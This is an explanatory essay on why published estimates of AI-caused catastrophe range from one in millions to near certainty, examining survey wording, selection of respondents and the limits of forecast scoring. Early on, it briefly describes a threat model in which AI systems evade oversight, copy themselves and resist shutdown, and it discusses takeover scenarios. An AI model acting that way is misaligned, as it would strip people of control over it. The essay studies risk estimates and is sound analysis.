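# Why expert estimates of AI catastrophe do not converge

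## How far apart are the published estimates, and what do they estimate?

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. People often state it without saying which outcome they mean or by when. The term was shorthand among AI researchers for years before it reached the general news in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), some of the field's most influential figures had been giving such numbers for years. Estimates range from about one in five million, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 99.99%, by the computer scientist Roman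 Yampolskiy.

Most accounts of how AI could do such harm follow one of two paths, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to design pathogens or attack infrastructure. Or people might lose control of AI systems that evade oversight, copy themselves and resist shutdown. The second path usually involves superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system yet.

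### What a probability means for something that happens once

An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction expresses how strongly a person expects it to happen. Someone who puts the probability at 10% considers extinction by AI as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A weather service's forecasts can be checked against outcomes, since rain should fall on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance. AI will cause human extinction once or not at all, so nobody can check an estimate of its probability this way.

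A person's estimates must be consistent with each other. Their probability of extinction by 2100, for example, cannot be lower than their probability of extinction by 2030, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2030. But two people can each be consistent while one estimates 0.001% and the other 90%, and the rules of probability don't favour either estimate.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, then added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, approvingly quotes Hinton's remark that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". That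 fairly describes how most people arrive at the number. But we can still learn something about people from their hunches, because someone who says 10% will not accept the same risks as someone who says one in a million.

### Which outcome, and by when?

In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity (roughly 800 million people) within a five-year period. Extinction means no humans are left, though the organisers of a large forecasting tournament in 2022 counted any population below 5,000 as extinction. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they had split the idea of existential catastrophe into separate questions about catastrophe and extinction.

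Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defined it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some authors also count a future in which people live on but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. The Institute for Security and Technology instead asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, about one-eightieth of the tournament's threshold, and 40% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance.

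The same beliefs can give a person severalfold different values of p(doom), depending on which outcome counts as doom. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that humans would go extinct within 300 years in about a quarter of cases where AI systems took over. Someone who accepts that guess and puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35% has a p(doom) of 35% if doom means takeover and about 9% if it means extinction.

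Hinton's published figures show the same problem. In December 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. A few months later TechSpot reported the same range from him, but for AI eventually taking control away from humans. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% for extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). These figures don't establish a trend, because they don't all estimate the same outcome.

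Figures also change as outlets repeat them. In 2024 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy how likely superintelligent AI was to destroy all human civilisation within a hundred years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy replies that permanent control of such a system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Fridman gives Yampolskiy's figure in the introduction, as 99.99% with "many more nines". Business Insider reported 99.9% for human extinction, which is a different event, since civilisation could end with a hundred million people still alive. Shendruk changes a deadline, quoting Hubinger's "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, and then giving it as 2030 a few lines later.

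### The range

Organised studies avoid some of this by asking many people the same written question. They usually recruit from two pools. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. Domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of the risk in question, here AI or existential risk. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people from both pools made forecasts and tried to persuade one another (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

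Studies like this one normally publish the median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked. The mean, or average, can be quite different. In February 2026, 59 people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety, gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, because a cluster of very high answers raised the mean but not the median. Respondents could still interpret the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10% and saw most of the danger in disempowerment. Another would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future.

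The XPT medians for AI are older, but the AI experts and superforecasters answered identical questions. Hadshar and the institute give the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 12%, and of extinction as 3%. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, so the experts' were about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. The superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI was still about five times their figure for extinction by nuclear war. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

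*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from May and June 2026, found that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Harford describes another recent project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

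Among individuals, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He was answering a question about p(doom), which according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) concerned the destruction of humanity, but his answer is vaguer than that. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and founder of AMI Labs, gives no percentage and says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

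Thorstad's figure comes from 2021, when he was one of several reviewers of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at 0.00002%. Another reviewer put it above 77%. Thorstad remains sceptical of arguments like Carlsmith's, which rely on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and avoiding shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this hypothesis establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity.

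| Who | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% or more | Destruction of human civilisation | 100 years | 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast; Business Insider |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Over 95% | Extinction | None given | Listed September 2026 | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | Extinction | None given | Listed September 2026 | Shendruk |
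| 59 AI safety leaders (median) | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | February 2026 | Summit survey |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and Tesla | Up to 20% | Not specified | None given | Reported September 2026 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | 30 years | December 2024 | Madhyamam |
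| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | None given | 2025 | TechSpot |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | Extinction | None reported | September 2026 | Semafor |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | 10 years | September 2026 | Axios |
| Expert panel (median) | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | Catastrophe | 2100 | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
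| AI forecasting systems | Under 5% | Catastrophe | 2050 | 2026 | Harford |
| Yann LeCun | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not specified | None given | Reported September 2026 | Axios |
| *Older figures, now history* | | | | | |
| XPT AI experts (median) | 12% | Catastrophe | 2100 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts (median) | 3% | Extinction | 2100 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
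| XPT superforecasters (median) | 2.13% | Catastrophe | 2100 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction | 2100 | October 2022 | Hadshar |
| Toby Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 2020 | Hadshar |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe | 2070 | 2021 | Review of Carlsmith's report |

Few of these rows are comparable. Amodei and the summit's median respondent both gave 25%, but Amodei named neither an outcome nor a date, while the summit question included both. Hubinger and Ord both gave 10%, but Hubinger is much more alarmed because his estimate covers ten years, while Ord's covers a century and includes outcomes that people survive.

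### Disagreement inside each group

In the XPT, whose individual answers are public, superforecasters differ from one another far more than their median differs from the AI experts' median. On extinction by 2100, the highest answer from a superforecaster is about 100 billion times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differ by less than a factor of ten. The medians alone suggest a dispute between worried experts and calm generalists.

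The 29 AI experts were closer together on the same question. Most of their answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower. For extinction by 2030, however, their answers spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The group that agreed most closely was 15 specialists in existential risk generally, whose answers for 2100 differed by one or two orders of magnitude. Answers from the 2026 summit respondents ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

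The factor of 100 billion compares just two people, and one eccentric low answer can produce a ratio that large. However, more than one or two people gave very low answers. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million looks like an outlier among the named individuals, but it would not have been in the lowest tenth of the estimates from the XPT's superforecasters.

A precise median does not imply agreement. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out how narrow the statistical margins were around the medians for extinction from all causes. For superforecasters, the upper bound was only about twice the lower. Such a margin describes how precisely the study located the group's median. That precision depends mostly on how many answers lie close to the median, so the margin can be narrow even when the highest and lowest answers are far apart.

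An ordinary percentage scale hides nearly all of this. On a ten-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, each percentage point takes up a millimetre, so the superforecasters' median of 0.38% sits less than half a millimetre from the left end. Half of the superforecasters' estimates fall within that pencil stroke's width, which also contains one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. On a logarithmic scale, each factor of ten takes up the same length. The step from one in a billion to one in a hundred million is as long as the step from 1% to 10%, so the low estimates are far enough apart to distinguish.

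The two groups disagree more about extinction by 2100 than by 2030 if the gap is measured in percentage points, but less if it is measured as a ratio. For 2030, the XPT medians were 0.02% among AI experts and 0.0001% among superforecasters, a difference of about 0.02 percentage points and a factor of 200. For 2100, the difference is 2.6 percentage points and the factor is eight. Percentage points matter more for judging how much danger one group sees that the other does not, while ratios are a better guide to how much evidence it would take to bring a person from one view to the other.

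Logarithmic scales also hide some differences, those between high probabilities. Estimates of 50% and 99.99% are less than a third of a tenfold step apart, yet the first implies an even chance of survival and the second a chance of one in 10,000. The difference is clearer in odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't), which are 1:1 for the first estimate and 9,999:1 for the second.

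Seven of the XPT's superforecasters and domain experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, which a logarithmic scale cannot show. Zeros can be plotted as one in a quadrillion, but that value is arbitrary, and a different one would make the plotted spread wider or narrower. The choice doesn't affect the median or the quartiles, which depend only on the rank of the answers. A standard deviation of the logarithms must exclude zeros, so it understates the spread. The factor of 100 billion also excludes them. Shendruk plots the tournament's answers on a "pseudo-log" axis, which can show zero and stretches the region between 1% and 10%, but still squeezes the tiny answers together.

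Some participants who answered zero may have rounded down. Anyone who meant exactly zero has taken a position that no evidence can change, because zero odds multiplied by any factor are still zero.

### What better surveys could and could not remove

Some of the spread in the published estimates comes from how they were collected rather than from disagreement about the risk. Survey designers could specify the same outcome and deadline, test whether respondents answer differently in percentages and in odds (members of the public give vastly different answers), report how they recruited respondents, and repeat the questions as AI changes. Estimates from such surveys would span a narrower range than those in the table above.

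The XPT specified the outcome and the deadline, so careless wording cannot explain why its forecasts still spanned eleven orders of magnitude. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

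The estimates differ partly because forecasters have no track record that bears on the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The record so far therefore gives neither group a reason to defer to the other. The systems that people fear most do not exist yet, so no one can test them, and each forecaster has to decide how far today's models are a guide to later ones.

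People also start from different threat models, or accounts of the steps by which AI would cause a catastrophe, and these determine which observations they count as evidence. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptical and worried forecasters whose estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. The forecasters looked for questions that would be answered within a few years and might narrow the gap, and they expected the best of these to narrow it by about one point.

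## How much of the spread comes from the wording and from who is asked?

Researchers have moved people's estimates much further than one percentage point just by changing how they ask.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most striking case is a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute put the XPT's extinction questions to several hundred people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures lay between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. The institute then showed the same people eight or ten rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Karger told 80,000 Hours that the medians fell to one in 15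 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter a 600,000-fold drop.

The organisers changed the form of the answer and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The examples certainly mattered. When the organisers later cut the least likely events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number still on it. These respondents may have had no opinion about one in 30 million and meant only that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything they could think of. Karger isn't sure how to read their answers. It would be a mistake to treat one in 30 million as the public's real estimate and 2% as the distorted one.

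According to Karger, people learn what probabilities feel like from their own lives, where most events are fairly common, so when they give a low number they often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Asking for percentages probably makes this worse, because people mostly see percentages in places like election forecasts, where the figures tend to lie between 5 and 95, and see "1 in X" when they read about lotteries. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement remarked that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and one in a thousand like a high one.

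Mistakes also tend to raise low estimates, because someone who thinks the probability is almost zero can err much further upwards than downwards. If 95 people out of 100 answer zero and the other five misread the question and answer 50%, the mean is 2.5%. The median stays at zero, which is a good reason for studies to report it.

Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, and she raised her estimate to one in 70,000. The right answer is about one in 50,000. The institute has been testing techniques like this on questions with known answers, and in early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate estimates than others. But a method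 that works for deaths by lightning, which statisticians can count, may not work for extinction by AI, for which they have no such count.

When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees expected a weaker effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect half as strong on a logarithmic scale would divide an estimate by almost 800. However, many of the XPT's superforecasters gave tiny estimates even when answering in percentages.

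The XPT contains another hint that people's habits with numbers affect their estimates. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. They may share a belief that civilisation is fragile, but the same pattern would appear if some people write down larger numbers than others for anything improbable.

### How AI researchers answered three versions of a question

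AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that each participant was given one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. The second added a limit of 100 years. The third asked for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

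The median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the version about control. It should have been no higher for the control version, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups' answers were inconsistent with each other. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit made no difference to the median, though it should lower the answer of anyone who sees some danger after the next century.

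Forecasts of AI progress showed a similar effect. Surveyed researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task much earlier than they expected it to be able to automate every occupation, even though occupations consist of tasks. The size of the difference surprised the team that ran the survey.

The 5% has become a standard figure for AI researchers' views on extinction, but the question also covered disempowerment that people survive. The figure is also three years old, and the 2023 edition of the survey still seems to be the latest with published results. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results of a 2024 edition as coming soon.

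### The 23% that no expert had stated

Researchers can also misdescribe what they asked when they write up their results. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first findings of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" rather than "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, but the institute reported this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and outperforming any human software engineer.

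Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the problem. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The expert should then give a probability of 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, that the panel chooses "rapid". Reporting that figure as the expert's own probability of rapid progress would overstate the expert's belief by more than half.

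Predicting a share of the votes is different again. Say the same expert expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities, is 26%. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so 26% is the expert's best answer, even though the expert doesn't expect the share to be 26% in either case. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 10%. Few respondents are likely to have worked this out. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and the superforecaster David Mathers later admitted that he had answered the simpler question about progress itself.

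The authors corrected the report, which now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. They also defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but the institute will be able to count the votes and see who forecast them well. Karger added that none of the report's five main findings depended on this one question. titotal accepted that, but replied that a forecast of a 50% vote could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panellists will vote at random. Asking people directly for their probability, and adding a separate question that can be scored, would distinguish the two. The correction made the report accurate, but readers still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind.

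Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario, the lowest option available, assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. Yet some people had told the researchers behind the report that they thought AI had already reached that scenario. Panellists who read the same description so differently may have meant different things by the same answer.

Errors like this can carry over into estimates of risk. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe were 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. Using those medians and ignoring everything between slow and rapid, the overall risk is 3.8% if rapid progress has a 23% chance and 4.9% if it has a 36% chance. The difference matters, but it is small compared with the differences between forecasters.

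### Extinction, mass death and loss of control

How far apart two groups appear depends on which outcome they are asked about. In the XPT, the median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 20% and 9%. The experts' median was therefore six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for catastrophe.

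For AI alone, the choice between extinction and catastrophe matters less to the comparison between the two groups. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth of theirs. Forecasters thought extinction was much less likely than mass death because, for instance, millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them all. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any individual thinks, but the two groups seem to have made a similar allowance for the chance that some people would survive. They disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was.

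Some definitions of catastrophe don't require anyone to die. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term risks from AI gave a median estimate of 30% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended. That definition could include a future in which humanity survives for millions of years.

In the institute's follow-up study, sceptical and worried forecasters gave much closer estimates when the question had a broader definition and a later deadline. The worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%. That set included both extinction and cases in which AI led to the loss of at least half the population together with a large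 drop in wellbeing.

Karger concludes that the two groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous, and much less about whether it will. That may be right, but the organisers broadened the outcome as well as extending the deadline. If the sceptics' 30% reflected a constant annual risk, the risk by 2100 would be about 2.7%, which is 27 times the probability they gave for existential catastrophe. So they must expect most of the danger to come after 2100, or think losing half the population is far more likely than existential catastrophe, or both. The worried group's answers suggest they expect well over half of their thousand-year risk to fall within this century.

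### Who takes part

The organisers of the XPT looked for experts by approaching groups working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a serious threat to humanity. The organisers acknowledged that they could not claim the experts were representative of their fields.

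The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters (51% against 19%). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that superforecasters already forecast in their spare time, but spending several months on it is odd for a busy scientist, so the scientists who stayed may have been unusually open to unconventional ideas. If so, the experts' median is probably too high. Nobody seems to have tested this, but comparing the first forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed would be a partial test.

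Recruiting experts with no connection to this community creates a different problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. People often study the danger closely because it already worries them, and many who aren't worried have never looked into it. This makes it hard to find a well-informed group that wasn't also selected for its opinion.

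Self-selection might have a large effect on estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard University was in the 40–60% range before the event began. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, where the median among AI researchers had been 5%. The audience had chosen to come, which probably explains much of the difference. But they also picked from ranges instead of writing a number, the organisers had altered the question slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

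The AI Impacts survey reached a much broader group, but only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted responded. The invitation gave little detail about the topic, which should have limited any overrepresentation of worried people. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups were more likely to take part than others, but they could not check whether nonrespondents were less worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 91%, if they all did. The responses alone can't rule out either extreme, though neither is plausible.

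Some people, such as LeCun, decline to give a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* defends this position on the grounds that no reference class (a set of past cases to compare a new one with) is clearly correct. Anyone who refuses for this reason is missing from every median. Since these people tend to be sceptical of the danger, their absence probably raises published estimates. But counting them as zeros would be wrong, because someone who thinks no number is justified has not claimed that the risk is small.

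### The spread with the question held fixed

How respondents were selected probably explains much of the gap between the summit's median of 25%, the AI researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, though the questions differed too. Selection explains much less of the disagreement among the superforecasters, whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 billion, because they qualified through their forecasting records and few had links to effective altruism.

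The participants all read the same briefing, which may have made their estimates closer together than their opinions were. It listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. One participant, whose own estimate for extinction was 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme position and had not wanted to go above it.

Some of the remaining spread may come from the difficulty of expressing small probabilities. One forecaster's one in a million and another's one in a billion could reflect the same feeling that AI won't cause extinction. But even if we treat every answer below one in a thousand as "negligible", the XPT's AI experts still range from negligible to near certainty. Going from 0.1% to 99% raises the odds from 1:999 to 99:1, a factor of about 100,000. People can tell a remote possibility from something they expect to happen, even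 if they find it hard to tell one in a million from one in a billion.

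## Why can a forecasting record not show who is right?

If one forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% and another at 99%, their past records cannot show who is right. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting well in the past, but the usual scoring methods need many questions with known answers and work worst for events that hardly ever happen.

### How forecasters are scored

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

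The Brier score, a common measure of overall accuracy, is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

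The Brier score is also "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives an example of a rule that is not proper. Forecasters score the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher scores are better. Someone who believes rain is 80% likely can then expect 0.68 points for saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 points for claiming to be certain.

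Even a proper score may barely penalise mistakes about small probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. This error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.000081. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Scores based on the logarithm of the probability treat the two errors as similar in size, but they still penalise the 0.1% forecast only when the event happens. Over 100 independent questions with a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the events occurs. If none does, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time beats one who correctly said 1% on both types of score.

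Whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 is a single question, so luck matters even more. Suppose the true probability is 20%, and one forecaster says 20% while another says 0.12%. There is an 80% chance that no catastrophe happens and the second forecaster gets the better score, even though the first was exactly right. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

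It also takes many cases to show that an event is rare. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each independent case, the chance that it never happens in n cases is 0.999 to the power n, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 cases. It therefore takes about 3,000 cases without the event to support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of cases needed is roughly three divided by the rate. For a rate of 0.12% it is about 2,500 cases, and each case would have to be a separate 75-year period in which a civilisation develops advanced AI, whereas we have seen only the beginning of one such period.

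Superforecasters earned their records on much easier questions. The organisers of the US intelligence tournaments where they became known picked questions that were neither too easy nor too hard, so a good result there is weak evidence that someone can tell a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, describes forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, likewise considers excellent forecasters an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

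### What we can learn from quiet years

The passing years might still favour the sceptics, if only slowly. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. To update, a person multiplies their odds on the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio.

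The same two estimates, 20% and 0.12% over 75 years, are close to those of the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study. If the risk is the same every year, the higher estimate implies an annual risk of about 0.3% and a 97.07% chance of a decade without a catastrophe. The lower estimate implies a 99.98% chance. Such a decade is therefore about 1.03 times as likely under the lower estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would, after that decade, give the lower one a probability of 50.7%.

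Waiting longer hardly helps. If all 75 years pass without a catastrophe, the record favours the sceptic by only 1.25 to 1, because the worried forecaster also thought this was the most likely outcome. At the same annual risks, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about a thousand years without a catastrophe. Only a catastrophe could provide strong evidence quickly, favouring the higher estimate by about 180 to 1 if it happened within the first ten years.

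Much depends on the assumption that the risk is the same every year. Few worried forecasters would accept this, because most expect the danger to come with particular systems. The table below compares several ways of spreading the risk with an estimate of 0.12% spread evenly over 75 years.

| Higher estimate | Chance of ten quiet years | How far ten quiet years favour the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
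| 20%, spread evenly over 75 years | 97% | 1.03 to 1 |
| 20%, all of it after the first ten years | 100% | Not at all |
| 20%, all of it in the first ten years | 80% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 95%, spread evenly over 75 years | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 95%, all of it in the first ten years | 5% | 20 to 1 |

If someone thinks the danger will begin with the first superintelligent system, no number of years without a catastrophe before that system exists is evidence against their view. A year without a catastrophe just after it arrives would be much stronger evidence than an average one. But the two sides would first have to agree that the system had arrived, and a worried forecaster could always say that it hadn't.

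Only the case in the last row would come close to settling anything. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, people who were nearly certain of one and named a near date should lose most of their credibility. Evan Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% for the next ten years would lose much less, because ten years without a catastrophe would favour an estimate of nearly zero over his by only about 1.1 to 1.

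### What nuclear tests settled

Forecasters of nuclear war at least know what the weapons do. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, so physicists have been able to check their predictions of a bomb's effects against measurements.

One of the rules that passed this test is the cube-root law for blast. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its energy, known as its yield:

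$$d_2 = d_1 \left(\frac{W_2}{W_1}\right)^{1/3}$$

where W is the yield and d the distance. The cube root appears because the energy spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. If a one-kiloton bomb flattens houses up to 700 metres away, a one-megaton bomb, with 1,000 times the yield, flattens them up to 7 kilometres away, since the cube root of 1,000 is ten. (The height of the explosion has to grow in proportion too.) Anyone who had predicted 70 kilometres would have been proved wrong by the next large test.

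The probability of nuclear war has no such record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If every year carried the same independent risk, about 80 years without nuclear war would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above roughly 3.7%. An annual risk just under that limit would make nuclear war about 94% likely over the next 75 years, but a risk near zero would also fit the evidence. People therefore have to base their estimates partly on their views about deterrence, accidents and the leaders of nuclear states.

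In the XPT, the median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters, a twofold gap compared with nearly sixfold for AI. Both groups knew what the weapons do to a city, which probably helped keep the gap small. For extinction through nuclear war, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%, a gap of more than sevenfold. Nuclear tests are much less help in estimating that risk, because extinction would probably depend on how far the smoke from hundreds of burning cities cooled the climate, and no test has measured that.

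Forecasters have no record of how often AI catastrophes happen and no series of tests showing what a superintelligent system would do.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The XPT's organisers hoped to get round the problem by including questions that would be answered early. If people who did well on these questions also tended to give high estimates of long-run risk, or low ones, that would be a reason to favour their view.

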